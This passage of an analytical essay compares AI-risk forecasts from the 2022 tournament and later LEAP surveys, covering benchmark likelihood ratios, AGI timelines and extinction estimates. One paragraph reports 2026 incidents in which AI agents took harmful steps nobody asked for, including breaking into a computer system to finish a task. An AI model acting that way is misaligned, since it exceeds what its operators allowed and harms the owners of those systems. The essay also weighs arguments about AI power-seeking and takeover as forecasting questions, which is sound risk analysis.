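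LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the June directive because it came after the release. Panelists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI had already reached a dangerous level. Those who expected a late one took the same decision as a sign that voluntary restraint would replace government action. Neither interpretation shows whether governments will act in time when a company chooses not to hold back.

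### What nobody has been able to test

The most common argument for a low extinction forecast was that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. No event since 2022 bears on it directly. No AI system has tried to kill a large part of humanity, and better scores in mathematics are not evidence that AI could kill people in places as remote as the Sahara. The reply that AGI could invent new weapons is equally untested. Evidence about AI's abilities in biology or robotics could make parts of either argument more or less plausible, but it would fall far short of showing whether AI could kill all but the last 5,000 people.

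Later forecasters have also made the argument. In the LEAP survey on major risks, panelists with high and low forecasts agreed that faster AI progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

Sceptics in the institute's follow-up study objected that no real system had yet sought power in the way the theory predicted. The 2026 incidents weakened that objection, because agents took harmful steps their developers hadn't asked for. But breaking into a computer system to complete a task is very different from deciding to remove humanity as an obstacle, and a forecaster who thought the latter extremely unlikely in 2022 has little reason to change that view much.

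Sudden self-improvement is also still an open question, partly because people disagree about what the measurements mean. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research. METR commissioned it because some people think automating this research would transform the economy, while others looking at the same tests doubt it.

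### What the benchmark results are worth

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the benchmark results should change someone's views. For each result, we divide the probability the experts gave it by the probability the superforecasters gave it, using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
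| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Together, the four results favour the experts by a ratio somewhere between roughly 3 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer to 3 to 1. The higher figure comes from multiplying the four ratios, which would be right only if the results were independent, and they weren't. The lower figure is about the size of one typical ratio, and it treats all four results as a single surprise about the pace of AI.

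The choice matters a lot to a reader who started out trusting the superforecasters more. Suppose their record led her to think their view of AI progress was four times as likely to be right as the experts' view. Evidence of 65 to 1 would raise her confidence in the experts' view from 20% to 94%. Evidence of 3 to 1 would raise it only to 43%, so she would still think the superforecasters were slightly more likely to be right.

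Even then, she would have changed her mind only about the pace of AI progress, not about extinction. On the postmortem survey's figures, adopting the experts' forecast for AGI by 2070 would raise the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction following AGI only from about 0.13% to 0.2%. If the evidence made AGI by 2070 certain, their estimate would be only 1%, compared with the 6% that AI experts gave on the same assumption. Benchmark scores can't close the remaining gap, because it reflects a disagreement about what AGI would do.

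This calculation assumes that AGI is equally dangerous however quickly it comes, and LEAP's experts don't think so. The survey on major risks used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, and the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause one:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 are very close to the two medians from the 2022 tournament, 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. A typical LEAP expert's estimate apparently moves across most of that gap when the expert imagines a different pace of progress. If superforecasters reason in the same way, fast progress should have made them noticeably more worried about catastrophe. The comparison can't show that they do, because these are the experts' answers and the scenarios differ in much more than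 speed. One criticism in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* is that even the slow scenario depends on contested predictions, including how far machines will take over household chores.

### Why some predictions fail first

Predictions of slow progress can be proved wrong early. Someone who thinks AI won't win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad before 2035 can be proved wrong in 2025, whereas another year without extinction is little evidence against a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. We should therefore expect to see the sceptics' mistakes first, even if the sceptics turn out to be right about extinction.

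The Olympiad question shows how this can distort the record. Forecasters predicted the year in which an AI would win gold, and the question resolved in 2025 only because an AI won that year. If none had won, the question would presumably have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their caution. Without the Olympiad, the ratio for independent results falls from 65 to 17. The asymmetry doesn't explain the superforecasters' errors on the other three benchmarks, because those had fixed dates and a forecast could turn out too high as easily as too low.

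A sceptic can reply that the asymmetry protects people who predict disaster at a distant date, because they never have to admit a mistake. It would be odd, then, to treat their arguments as stronger whenever somebody else's forecast fails. If they expect a catastrophe, they should say what ought to happen first and count it as a failed forecast if it doesn't.

The reply is fair, and the sceptics can gain little support just by waiting. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the AI experts 99.65%, a ratio of 1.003. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the ratio for the extinction forecasts will be only 1.03. The sceptics therefore need intermediate predictions as much as their opponents do.

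### How later panels have moved

Later superforecasters expect AGI much sooner than those of 2022 did. In the LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so the answers can be set roughly beside those from 2022:

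| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts, all fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| 2022: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| 2026: most panelists agree AGI exists | about 40% by 2047 | about 40% by 2050 |

The experts have hardly changed their forecasts on this comparison, while the superforecasters have caught up with them and perhaps passed them. The superforecasters also expected faster progress in software, with AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

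The panels contain different people and use different definitions of AGI. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is demanding, but it leaves out physical work, which the 2022 survey's main definition included. These differences could account for some of the superforecasters' apparent change.

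A question that LEAP asked twice avoids the problem. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months. The groups had not spent those months trying to persuade each other, which suggests that events did more to bring them together than the tournament's debates had.

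A sceptic could answer that AGI is as far away as ever. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the median from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers as 2047, which was 24 years away. LEAP's expert median of 2050 was also 24 years away in 2026. The review leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The habit can't explain everything, since an earlier survey had put AGI 45 years away, but it would explain why the gap has stopped shrinking. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only slightly shorter timelines among forecasters who build detailed models.

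It is harder to say how views of the danger have changed. LEAP reports its forecasts of AI catastrophe for particular scenarios, so it has no single figure to compare with those from 2022. Other panels use "catastrophic" differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave 1% for 2030 even with rapid progress, so the two panels can't have had the same kind of event in mind.

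### What 2030 could show

The question most likely to separate the groups is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the argument that AGI is many breakthroughs away will have failed, unless the breakthroughs came very quickly. But he might affirm it because he uses a looser definition of AGI than most people, so his reasons would matter as much as his answer.

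The question about a single system with four abilities doesn't depend on one person's judgment. According to Hadshar, the AI experts' 90% range for its arrival began in 2029 and the superforecasters' began in 2035. A system that met the conditions by 2030 would therefore surprise both groups, but the superforecasters much more. However, developers may never test a system for all four abilities. The question on training efficiency has a similar weakness. Team 341 noticed in 2022 that nobody was submitting results to the leaderboard that OpenAI had set up to measure it.

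The economic questions may be a better test of the sceptics' reasons. If AI systems keep beating benchmarks while labour-force participation and the software industry's share of the economy barely change, the sceptics who doubted that test scores would translate into real power will have a good case. If both change a lot, they will lose one of their best remaining arguments about timing.

None of the tournament's 2030 questions tests the arguments about extinction directly, but a LEAP question comes closer. It concerns an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance that such an event would come by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at one in four. The event would show how an AI system caused serious harm and how quickly people stopped it.
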